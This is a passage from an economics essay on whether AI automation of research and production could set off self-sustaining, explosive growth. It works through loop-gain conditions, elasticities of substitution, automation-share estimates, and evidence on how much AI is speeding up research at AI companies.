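The loop is weaker if software researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental computing. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments and the condition is still r_S > 1. If it is below 1, fixed computing power limits research input however many researchers there are. An explosion then requires β < 0, in which case a constant number of human researchers could have caused one already.

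At an elasticity of exactly 1, labour and computing each have a fixed exponent. Let ε be the exponent on computing. With hardware fixed, only the labour part of research input grows, so the condition becomes

(1 − ε) × r_S > 1

In a competitive market, ε equals computing's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two thirds. All their estimates of r_S should therefore be divided by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the threshold. They also estimate returns directly from the growth of OpenAI's staff, computing and software efficiency. This gives an r_S of about 0.96 for labour and computing together and 0.32 for labour alone.

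Researchers may find ways around a shortage of computing power. They can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and better software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. But this reduction does not solve the problem if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, because the same software improvements make those runs larger too. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way, and existing estimates of the elasticity range from near 0 to above 1.

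As Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out, holding hardware fixed is itself a conservative assumption. If hardware grows, it speeds up software research both by running more AI researchers and by allowing more experiments. Let h stand for the hardware terms of the original condition:

h = f_Y + f_H r_H + f_A r_A / (1 − α)

Experimental computing then grows at h × g. Software research input grows at (1 − ε) f_S g + ε h g, and the gain becomes

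(1 − ε) f_S r_S + (1 + ε r_S) × h

With ε at two thirds and the other parameters as Davidson and colleagues set them, the gain in the six-year case falls from 1.33 to 0.88, which is too low for a singularity. To reach one, machines would have to do slightly more than 6% of the tasks outside software research instead of 5%. The requirement rises to 11% if r_H is 2 and to 16% if r_H is 1.

When automation advances equally in all four sectors, adding experiments to the model lowers the threshold instead, from 13% to 9%. Software research already uses experimental computing, which is an accumulable input, so better and more plentiful chips speed up that research even before machines replace any of its researchers.

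## When some tasks still need people

At an elasticity of substitution of 1, enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work, but in many jobs it can't. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them, but there are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and faster reading makes their other tasks more valuable.

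The objection to explosive growth generalises from such cases. Because tasks complement one another, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. As long as people do some of the tasks in production and in research, the supply of human work limits both. Partial automation therefore cannot cause explosive growth, however high r is.

### Output limited by its scarcest task

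Suppose that output needs two equally important tasks. Machines do one and 100 workers do the other, with each worker supplying one unit. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/M + 0.5/H)

where M is the amount of the machine task and H, here 100, is the amount of the human task. The table shows what happens as machines multiply.

| Machine task (M) | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Machines' share of income at elasticity 0.5 |
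|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 316 | 182 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 198 | 1% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 200 | 0% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, machines can at most double output. They become so plentiful that their price collapses, and nearly all income goes to the workers.

If research combines its tasks in the same way, research input R has a ceiling too. The growth rate of technology, R^λ / A^β, must then eventually fall as A rises, for any r, provided β is above 0. The loop gain r × q / ℓ leads to the same conclusion, because it falls towards 0 as machines multiply. Capital's share in research (q) falls towards 0, while labour's share in goods production (ℓ) rises towards 1.

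The argument depends on people remaining in research and on each hour of their time contributing a fixed amount. If people remained only in goods production, the gain would fall to r instead of 0, and growth could still explode if r were above 1.

### When automation keeps going

The ceiling of 200 also depends on which tasks people do. Suppose machines learn to do half of the human task. The 100 workers move to the other half, where they can supply 200 units, and that half makes up only a quarter of all the work. The ceiling becomes 1 / (0.25/200), or 800. In general, if L workers do a share u of all tasks and E is the elasticity, output cannot exceed

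A × L / u^(1/(1−E))

With E at 0.5, halving the human share of tasks quadruples the ceiling.

Aghion, Jones and Jones used this relationship to show that automation can produce balanced growth. If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, output per person grows in the long run at that percentage divided by 1 − E, even if A stays constant. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks every year gives 2% growth. Capital's share of income is stable because newly automated tasks raise it as much as falling machine prices lower it. This model fits the US record better than one with an elasticity of 1.

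Faster automation can do more than keep growth steady. Davidson and colleagues give a condition under which growth explodes despite an elasticity below 1. It follows from how spending divides between people and machines. Let M now stand for AI labour, L for human labour and f for the share of tasks that machines do. Each machine task gets M/f units of labour and each human task gets L/(1−f). If machine tasks become 1% more plentiful relative to human ones, their relative price falls by 1/E percent, so relative spending on each of them falls by (1−E)/E percent. Adding up over all tasks gives

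machine spending / human spending = [f/(1−f)]^(1/E) × (M/L)^(−(1−E)/E)

The right-hand side stays constant, so machines keep their share of spending, if the ratio of automated to human tasks, f/(1−f), grows (1−E) times as fast as AI labour per person, M/L.

This is enough because machines' share of spending measures how much an extra 1% of AI labour adds to the total labour input. At an elasticity of 1, that share is f. If the share doesn't fall, the sector responds to AI labour at least as strongly as it would in the model with elasticity 1, so meeting that model's thresholds still guarantees an explosion.

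An economy might start with machines doing 13% of the tasks in every sector and receiving 13% of spending on labour, roughly the threshold that Davidson and colleagues' parameters imply at an elasticity of 1. People then do 6.7 tasks for each one that machines do. If AI labour per person grows a thousandfold and the elasticity is 0.5, this ratio must fall by a factor of 1,000^0.5, or about 32, to 0.21 for machines to keep their 13% share of spending. Machines would then be doing 1/1.21, or about 83%, of the tasks.

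| Growth in AI labour per person | Automated share needed at elasticity 0.8 | At 0.5 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 19% | 32% | 49% |
| 1,000-fold | 37% | 83% | 97% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 70% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

So a small automated share may be enough to start an acceleration, but not to sustain one. As AI labour goes to infinity, the automated share has to approach 100%, and a single task that only people can ever do would eventually break the condition. But if only people could ever do 5% of tasks and the elasticity were 0.5, AI labour per person could grow about 16,000-fold before the condition failed.

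### Seventy years of automation

Whether human tasks will disappear fast enough is an empirical question. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimated how fast these tasks have disappeared so far. In its model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever costs less. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people.

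This lets Jones and Tonetti split productivity growth into a part that would have occurred on every task and a bonus for the tasks that machines do:

productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Total factor productivity in US private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and the capital share averaged 0.35. To find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti started with the growth of effective labour (labour adjusted for its productivity), which was 2.3% a year per unit of labour, and subtracted the part that came from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. At an automation rate of 1.7% a year and an elasticity of 0.3, that part is 1.7/0.7, or 2.4%, which leaves about −0.1% for the baseline. Machines must therefore have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least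 87% of productivity growth since then would have been lost.

No statistical agency records which tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti used an AI system, ChatGPT's Deep Research, to estimate this. For each sector, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do. For the car industry, for example, they requested tasks that existed in 1950 as well as today, such as attaching tyres. The system then classified each task, decade by decade, by whether machines did it, and divided partly automated tasks into subtasks. The estimated automated share for private business was 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti had considered using paid research assistants instead but decided that keeping their judgements consistent would be too difficult.

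The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If the true rate was only half that estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the accounting no longer shows that automation mattered much. In their January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link". That version put the gap at 5 points or more across sectors, but by March the minimum was about 3.

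The evidence for a low elasticity is better, though indirect. A survey of many studies puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also replace labour with capital by automating more tasks. They also note that information technology's share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has increased enormously. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, its share should have risen.

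A low elasticity leads to some surprisingly small numbers. If a share s of spending goes to a group of tasks, making those tasks free and unlimited multiplies output by

(1/(1−s))^(E/(1−E))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. They assume such work makes up a third of the economy. Output would then rise by less than 20% at an elasticity of 0.3, by 50% at 0.5 and by more than 200% at 0.75.

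The calculation for cognitive work assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into physical work, doubling its workforce, and were as productive as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be close to 50%, but it would still be a one-off. For growth to accelerate, the ideas that machines produce have to help automate the remaining tasks.

### Simulating the next decades

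Jones and Tonetti simulate a feedback loop in which output funds research, research adds to a stock of ideas, and ideas improve machines faster than people. As machines get better, firms hand them more tasks. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the returns to research are one third. A 1% increase in the stock of ideas makes people 0.5% more productive at their tasks, and machines either 4.1% or 10% more productive at theirs. The lower figure matches the history of US private business, while the higher one makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where machines' productivity grew 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people's.

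What happens to the last few human tasks is a separate assumption. In the baseline, machines can eventually do any given task, but at every date some tasks are still left for people. Capital's share of income then settles at about 0.36, so the baseline just meets Davidson and colleagues' speed condition in the long run. The loop gain is

r × (human improvement + machine improvement × capital share / labour share)

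where each improvement is the percentage gain from 1% more ideas. For private business this is ⅓ × (0.5 + 4.1 × 0.36/0.64), or about 0.95. For the computer calibration it is about 2.

A gain of 0.95 is just below the threshold. With population growth of 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19% a year, but growth takes a very long time to reach that rate when the gain is so close to the threshold. In the simulation, growth is only 2.5% in 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. These results hold whether machines eventually do every task, which leads to infinite income, or 3% of tasks always need people, which leads to growth of 0.5% a year. The two paths are nearly indistinguishable for the first 75 years. In an earlier version, even full automation took about two centuries to produce infinite income, according to Balsinde's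 (2026) summary in *Past Automation and Future AI*.

If the whole economy resembles computing, growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti consider this slow for a gain of 2 and attribute the delay to the tasks people still do. But much of the delay comes from the stock of ideas, which initially grows by only about 1% a year. With β = 3 and a gain of 2.06, x is about 3.2, so the formula t* = 1/(x g₀) puts the blow-up 31 years away even if capital always keeps pace with output.

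The private business result is more fragile than its 2.5% growth rate suggests. If the long-run capital share were 0.38 instead of 0.36, the gain would exceed 1. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% annual improvement in human performance by introspection. To match the data, they had to assume that other influences, such as worsening misallocation of resources, currently reduce annual growth by 0.6 percentage points. This drag slowly disappears in the simulation, which by itself could account for much of the rise in growth from 2% to 2.5%.

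Jones's updated figures, in slides from May 2026, show slightly faster growth if past patterns continue and noticeably faster growth in the computer scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere". Growth in that scenario reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives the year as 2040 and the elasticity in the newer version as 0.2.

### Whether the past is a guide

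The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It mainly disputes how fast automation will proceed, because the elasticity between tasks stops mattering for human labour once people no longer do any essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them. Their model treats AI as a continuation of earlier automation, in which each machine took over a few tasks, but newer systems can transfer what they learn from one task to another.

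This is a reasonable objection to extrapolating from the private business data, but the alternative forecast assumes that robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. The evidence for this is mostly cognitive benchmarks and demonstrations of robot dexterity. Jones's counterexample is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for them in 2005. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing tasks such as rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergarten classes for at least several more decades. If just a few tasks like these still need people, they could hold back the whole economy at an elasticity of 0.2 or 0.3.

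Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the structure of the model instead. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines on every task in fixed proportions. In practice, the tasks that limit overall output would be the most profitable to automate, so firms would direct research towards them. Coey also notes that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it has no loop in which AI improves AI. And AI might change the parameters themselves, for example by helping scientists to find and combine earlier work, which would lower β.

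The point about directed research seems the strongest. In the model, firms switch to machines when wages rise, but researchers never concentrate on the tasks where a breakthrough would be worth most. If they did, human tasks would disappear faster than past averages suggest. How much faster depends on whether the remaining tasks are intrinsically hard to automate or nobody has tried hard enough. Firms had an incentive to automate expensive labour throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti measured, so the historical rate already reflects some directed effort.

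Coey's proposal to add "digital workers" as a third input would have a limited effect because Jones and Tonetti's capital can already be accumulated and can replace labour completely on any task that machines can do. A separate stock of digital workers would matter if it improved or accumulated much faster than ordinary capital. The computer scenario assumes roughly this for the whole economy. Finally, Coey suggests that machines could make people better at the tasks they still do, as well as replacing them. If ideas raised human performance by 1% instead of 0.5% for each 1% of progress, the gain for private business would rise from 0.95 to about 1.1.

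### AI research with hardware held fixed

Similar reasoning applies within AI research, where human tasks might disappear much more quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines whether software progress could sustain its own acceleration while the number of human researchers and the computing power that runs AI researchers both stay fixed. Software progress lets AI do more of the research tasks (capability, in Tadepalli's terms) and lets the same hardware do more work on the tasks AI can already do (efficiency).

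Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by a% and shrinks the share of tasks that need people by c%. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

λ × a > β

λ × c > (1−E) × β

Each condition removes a different ceiling on research input. One ceiling is the total supply of human and AI labour. On fixed hardware, that supply grows only with efficiency, so if efficiency improves too slowly, wider capability just spreads the same computing power over more tasks. The other ceiling is L / u^(1/(1−E)), where u is the share of tasks that need people. If u shrinks too slowly, those tasks limit research input however much AI labour is added to the automated ones. In the long run, the lower ceiling determines whether progress accelerates, so fast improvement in efficiency cannot make up for a slow fall in u, or vice versa.

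These conditions are weaker than the one from Davidson and colleagues because they do not require machines to keep their share of spending. If c/(1−E) is larger than β/λ but smaller than a, human tasks absorb an ever larger share of the cost of research, yet they still disappear fast enough for progress to explode.

Dividing each left-hand side by its right-hand side gives a ratio that must exceed 1. The ratio for efficiency is Tadepalli's r_S of 1.07. The estimate for capability is new and starts from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An AI model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon of the best AI models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, which the growth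 model holds fixed.

Tadepalli converts longer horizons into automated tasks by assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and uses the tasks in METR's tests to estimate how working time is spread over tasks of different lengths. On the best fit, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Software progress alone would then shrink the human share by about 69% a year. With an elasticity of 0.61 and the recent growth in laboratory staff, a 28% annual decline would be enough, and the capability ratio is 3.45.

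The rest of the economy looks very different. Jones and Tonetti found that only 1.7% of human tasks disappeared each year, or about 4% in the computer industry. Part of the difference is real, because AI systems are much better at software than at most physical work. Part of it may come from METR's tasks, which have a clear scope and automatic scoring. Deciding which question to study has neither, and a model that can finish an eight-hour programming task cannot necessarily do an hour of this kind of work.

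The estimate also depends on very few long tasks. In the sample that Tadepalli uses, METR has timed people on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Fitting the distribution to tasks above one hour instead reduces the share of remaining work that each doubling automates from 60% to about 30%, and the ratio from 3.45 to about 1.4. Changing the elasticity from 0.61 to 0 has almost the same effect. With both changes, the ratio is about 0.5, well below the threshold.

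Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Ratio | Best estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Progress explodes in 49% of the simulations. In another 37% only efficiency falls short, in 7% only capability does, and in the remaining 7% both do. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges are meant to span the published evidence and the data are noisy. For instance, the staff growth figure comes mostly from the period since late 2022, while the main efficiency figure covers only April 2024 to November 2025. The safer conclusion is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its ratio is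 the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress explode, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The model covers a transition in which people always do some of the research. If AI took over the last human tasks, only efficiency would matter, not the capability condition. The model also treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task, such as choosing what to investigate, as just a more efficient way of doing that task. This could understate what AI with exceptional research judgement would add.

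### Whether computing can replace researchers

No one has directly measured the elasticity between research tasks that people do and those that AI does, so Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an economic model built by Epoch AI. The closest evidence comes from Whitfill and Wu, who estimated how easily AI companies substitute computing power for research staff. They got very different answers from two ways of counting computing power.

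Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they count all the computing power that companies use for research. At that value, a 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages would raise computing per researcher by more than 2.5%, so the two are good substitutes. The estimate falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they count only how many experiments the companies could run at the scale of the largest models. An elasticity of substitution cannot normally be negative, so this is best read as zero, meaning that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

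These estimates concern computing for training runs and experiments, whereas Tadepalli's elasticity concerns computing that runs AI researchers. If they are used as a rough guide to the elasticity between tasks, neither overturns the best estimate for capability, because the capability condition holds automatically when the elasticity is above 1, and the ratio is still about 1.3 when it is 0. The estimates are also relevant to the shortage of computing for experiments, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. If large experiments are irreplaceable, fixed hardware would stop the acceleration even if AI could do every task that human researchers now do.

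## How much research is automated now

The lowest thresholds so far, 13% for all four sectors and 17% for software and chip research, are low enough that AI might already have passed them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a widely shared post that misreported this figure as the share of Anthropic's engineers who had moved to AI agents. The figure is a share of code, which is not the f of the growth models, and most other figures that AI companies publish don't measure f either.

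### Measures of automation

Taken literally, f is a share of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that nobody can observe it, because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Anthropic has taken a step towards such a list by sorting the work on its models into 378 categories, weighting each by staff time and rating how far AI has automated it. It has published only aggregate results.

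Tests of AI models show which tasks AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it for them, but the result depends on how the tester counts. Suppose a model does four fifths of the work on every task in a test but finishes none of them to the standard expected of a researcher. A tester who counts only finished tasks would put the automated share at zero. That estimate of f is too low, because a model that does most of a task can still save a researcher a lot of work.

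The share of code written by AI leaves out everything else researchers do and weights every line equally. AI also does work that people would otherwise have skipped. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, such tasks made up 27% of the work employees did with Claude.

Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered an earlier METR experiment. Programmers in that experiment believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

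Measuring how much AI speeds up research would avoid the problem of self-reports. But it would give the total effect of AI compared with having none, while the growth models depend on the effect of having slightly more AI.

### The effect of 1% more AI labour

In the gain for four sectors, f_S is the percentage by which research input in software grows when AI labour grows by 1%. It equals the automated share of tasks only when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. When tasks complement one another and AI labour is plentiful, f_S is smaller than that share.

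Even after machine work has greatly sped up research, further increases in machine work can have little effect on output. In the earlier example of two complementary tasks, a hundredfold increase in machine work nearly doubled output, but a further 1% increase would raise output by only 0.01%.

The same problem arises with real data. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other elasticities give nearly the same answer, because researchers who can code faster change how they divide their time.

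| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.8-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9-fold |

The third column, the share of time that researchers now spend coding, matters most for the threshold because it is an upper limit on f_S in Kwa's model. If coding became another 1% faster, researcher output would rise by that share of 1%, and 1% more AI labour can speed up coding by at most 1%. Almost the same speed-up can therefore give upper limits on f_S as different as 3.5% and 83%. Kwa rejects the first row because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time on code, but the remaining range is very wide.

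### Why cost shares help

We can estimate the response without knowing the elasticity. Suppose a laboratory spends $90 million a year on researchers and $10 million on running AI. If it has divided this budget well, the last dollar spent on AI produces as much research as the last dollar spent on researchers. Otherwise, it could get more research by shifting money from one to the other.

Suppose the laboratory now buys 1% more of both, which costs $1 million and yields 1% more research input. Of that million, $100,000 pays for AI. Because a dollar buys the same amount of research whichever of the two it is spent on, AI accounts for a tenth of the increase. An extra 1% of AI labour on its own therefore raises research input by 0.1%, which is 1% multiplied by AI's 10% share of the cost.

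In symbols, let M be AI labour at price p and L human labour at wage w, and let F_M and F_L be the extra research from one more unit of each. Minimising cost requires

F_M / p = F_L / w

With constant returns to scale, research input is R = M × F_M + L × F_L. Combining the two equations gives

M × F_M / R = pM / (pM + wL)

The left side is the percentage response to a 1% increase in AI labour, and the right side is AI's share of spending. Duplicated work doesn't violate the assumption of constant returns, because λ accounts for it separately.

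AI could write 80% of a laboratory's code and still account for only 10% of its research costs, because code has become cheap and people still do most of the expensive work, such as choosing experiments and checking results. If AI's share of costs, f_S, is 0.1 and the elasticity of substitution is 1, doubling AI labour raises research input by 7%. Using AI's share of code instead would wrongly give 74%.

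Reaching the 13% and 17% thresholds takes a fairly modest budget. For a researcher who costs $500,000 a year, AI's share of labour costs reaches 13% when the company spends about $75,000 a year on AI for that person, and 17% at about $100,000. A leading AI company could well be spending that much. The calculation should value computing at what it could earn elsewhere, such as from serving customers, not just at the cost of electricity.

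The argument depends on companies spending wisely. If a company cannot get enough chips, or its staff have not yet learned to use AI well, another 1% of AI labour would add more than the cost share implies. It would add less if people run AI agents for fun or have them write things nobody needs. Kwa's examples of such uses from METR include a tool for visualising how a project's tasks depend on one another.

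### Computing for AI researchers and for experiments

AI laboratories also need computing for experiments. If the laboratory in the example spends another $200 million on experiments, AI's share of all research costs falls from 10% to 3.3%. But f_S is still 10%, because it is AI's share of labour costs, where labour includes both people and AI researchers. The factor 1 − ε in the condition already accounts for experiments. With ε at two thirds, 1% more AI labour raises research input by a third of 0.1%, or 0.033%, which matches the 3.3% share. Using 3.3% as f_S would therefore count the experiments twice.

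When an AI agent designs and launches a training run, the computing used for its reasoning belongs to f_S and the computing used for the training run belongs to ε. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing takes two thirds of research spending, but f_S cannot be estimated from this figure because it does not show how much of that computing runs AI researchers.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on an AI company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

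The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

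Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions protect information that could help other developers move faster. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which concerns a doubling of the pace of progress rather than a loop gain of 1.

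In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's estimate and works out how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. AI systems improve through better software and more computing for training. If only software speeds up, it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not increase, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required multiple is perhaps ten. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a multiple of about twelve.

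Kwa's estimate from code output is much lower. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour and unchanged experiments, a 2.8-fold rise in researcher output makes research only 1.8 times as fast. If AI writes longer code for the same purpose, as an earlier experiment suggests, the rise in researcher output could be close to twofold. Staff reports also varied widely. Anthropic employees reported a median fourfold rise in productivity in March 2026, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that employees who had thought carefully about it would have said something closer to 1.5-fold. Six months of model improvements may explain some of the disagreement with Cotra.

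Another possibility is that Anthropic ran many more experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing. Suppose AI triples researchers' productivity. With exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing, software research becomes 1.8 times as fast if computing stays the same, but three times as fast if computing also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once growth in research computing is included. METR's finding that training computing does not explain the acceleration is compatible with this if most of the additional computing went to experiments. The extra experiments count towards the loop gain only if AI progress paid for them, through cheaper chips or higher revenue.

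Even a tenfold rise in labour productivity would not be enough to determine f_S, because the implied value depends on how easily AI can substitute for human researchers. If the two were perfect substitutes, AI would be doing nine tenths of the effective work and f_S would be 0.9. If they are strong complements, f_S could be a few percent.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu and eight other economists (2026) make the most direct attempt to multiply the feedback effects together. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger. They also warn that AI might improve at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work, which is a particular concern for an index based on well-specified tasks.

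Software research on its own is probably below its threshold. If r_S is about 1, AI would have to do nearly all research labour to reach the threshold, and people clearly still do much of it. At the highest estimate of r_S, 1.89, AI would need to do only 53% if experiments didn't matter, and the evidence doesn't rule out a share that large. But if experiments have an exponent of two thirds, even complete automation would leave the software loop below 1.

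### Google's steady pace

A few weeks before METR's assessment, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the company's own AI research. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration, although some parts of the work, which still involves people, are becoming automated.

AI may contribute substantially to research even when progress is only steady. Ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more research input, and AI may now supply growth in that input that once came from hiring. Knowing that people are still involved is not enough to determine AI's share of the cost, because a person might spend a minute approving one piece of AI work and a week on another.

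### Scientists' hours

In other research fields, the benefit of AI is easiest to express as hours saved. Suppose AI saves a scientist seven hours a week.

The seven hours saved are 17.5% of a 40-hour week, but this figure measures the total benefit of AI and isn't comparable with a 17% threshold for the response to 1% more AI. A scientist who costs $120,000 a year and uses a $200 monthly subscription has an AI cost share of 2%. The scientist saves far more than the subscription costs because the first uses of AI are the most valuable. The true response to more AI could be above 2% if laboratories are still slow to adopt it.

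Saving time on some research steps also does not increase discoveries proportionally if other steps take as long as before. Google DeepMind describes validation as a new bottleneck in science that uses AI agents.

If spending of this kind is typical, general research is well below 13%. The exact figure hardly matters, because general research has a coefficient of only 0.53 in the four-sector condition. Even a 17.5% response would add only 0.09 to the gain.

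The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit for goods production. In the figures Jones and Tonetti used, all information technology received only 3.0% of US business income, so AI's share of combined spending on labour and AI was below 5%. That share has surely risen since, but probably not to 13%.

### Chips decide the total

Chip research matters most, because Davidson and colleagues give it a coefficient of 5, but its automated share is the hardest of the four to estimate. METR and Google assessed research on AI models, not on chips. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange components on several generations of its own AI chips, but layout is one step in a long process that also includes circuit design, materials and manufacturing equipment. Knowing which steps are automated also isn't enough to work out their share of research costs. It is therefore unclear whether the automated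 share of chip research is above or below 20%, the level that would be enough without automation elsewhere.

The table gives rough estimates of the share of chip research labour that AI would have to account for to bring the total gain to 1. They assume that AI's share is 3% in goods production and 2% in general research, and use Davidson and colleagues' values for the other parameters.

| AI's share of software research labour | Chip share needed if research uses only labour | Chip share needed if experiments have an exponent of two thirds |
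|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 11% |
| 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 8% |

When the model includes experiments, the share of chip research that must be automated to reach the threshold barely changes as software research goes from mostly human to mostly automated. Better figures for f_S from AI laboratories would therefore not settle whether the combined loop is above its threshold. If AI already accounts for a tenth of chip research labour, the model puts the economy close to the threshold. This result assumes an r_H of 5, and with an r_H of 2 the required chip shares would all be two and a half times as large.

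## Whether growth would really become infinite in finite time

When the loop gain is above 1, the simplest growth models predict a date on which output becomes infinite. Curves of this kind have a poor record of predicting dates. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the curve N = C / (t* − t) to two thousand years of world population. Their date for infinite population, t*, was Friday, 13 November 2026, which has passed with world population still finite.

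The curve stopped fitting the data decades earlier. It implies a growth rate of 1 / (t* − t), which averages 2.4% a year in the 1980s, but by then falling birth rates had reduced actual population growth to 1.8% in Kremer's data.

A growth model with a gain above 1 implies that growth accelerates and that output passes every finite level before a fixed date. Growth can accelerate for a long time even though the second implication is false.

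### What a blow-up date means

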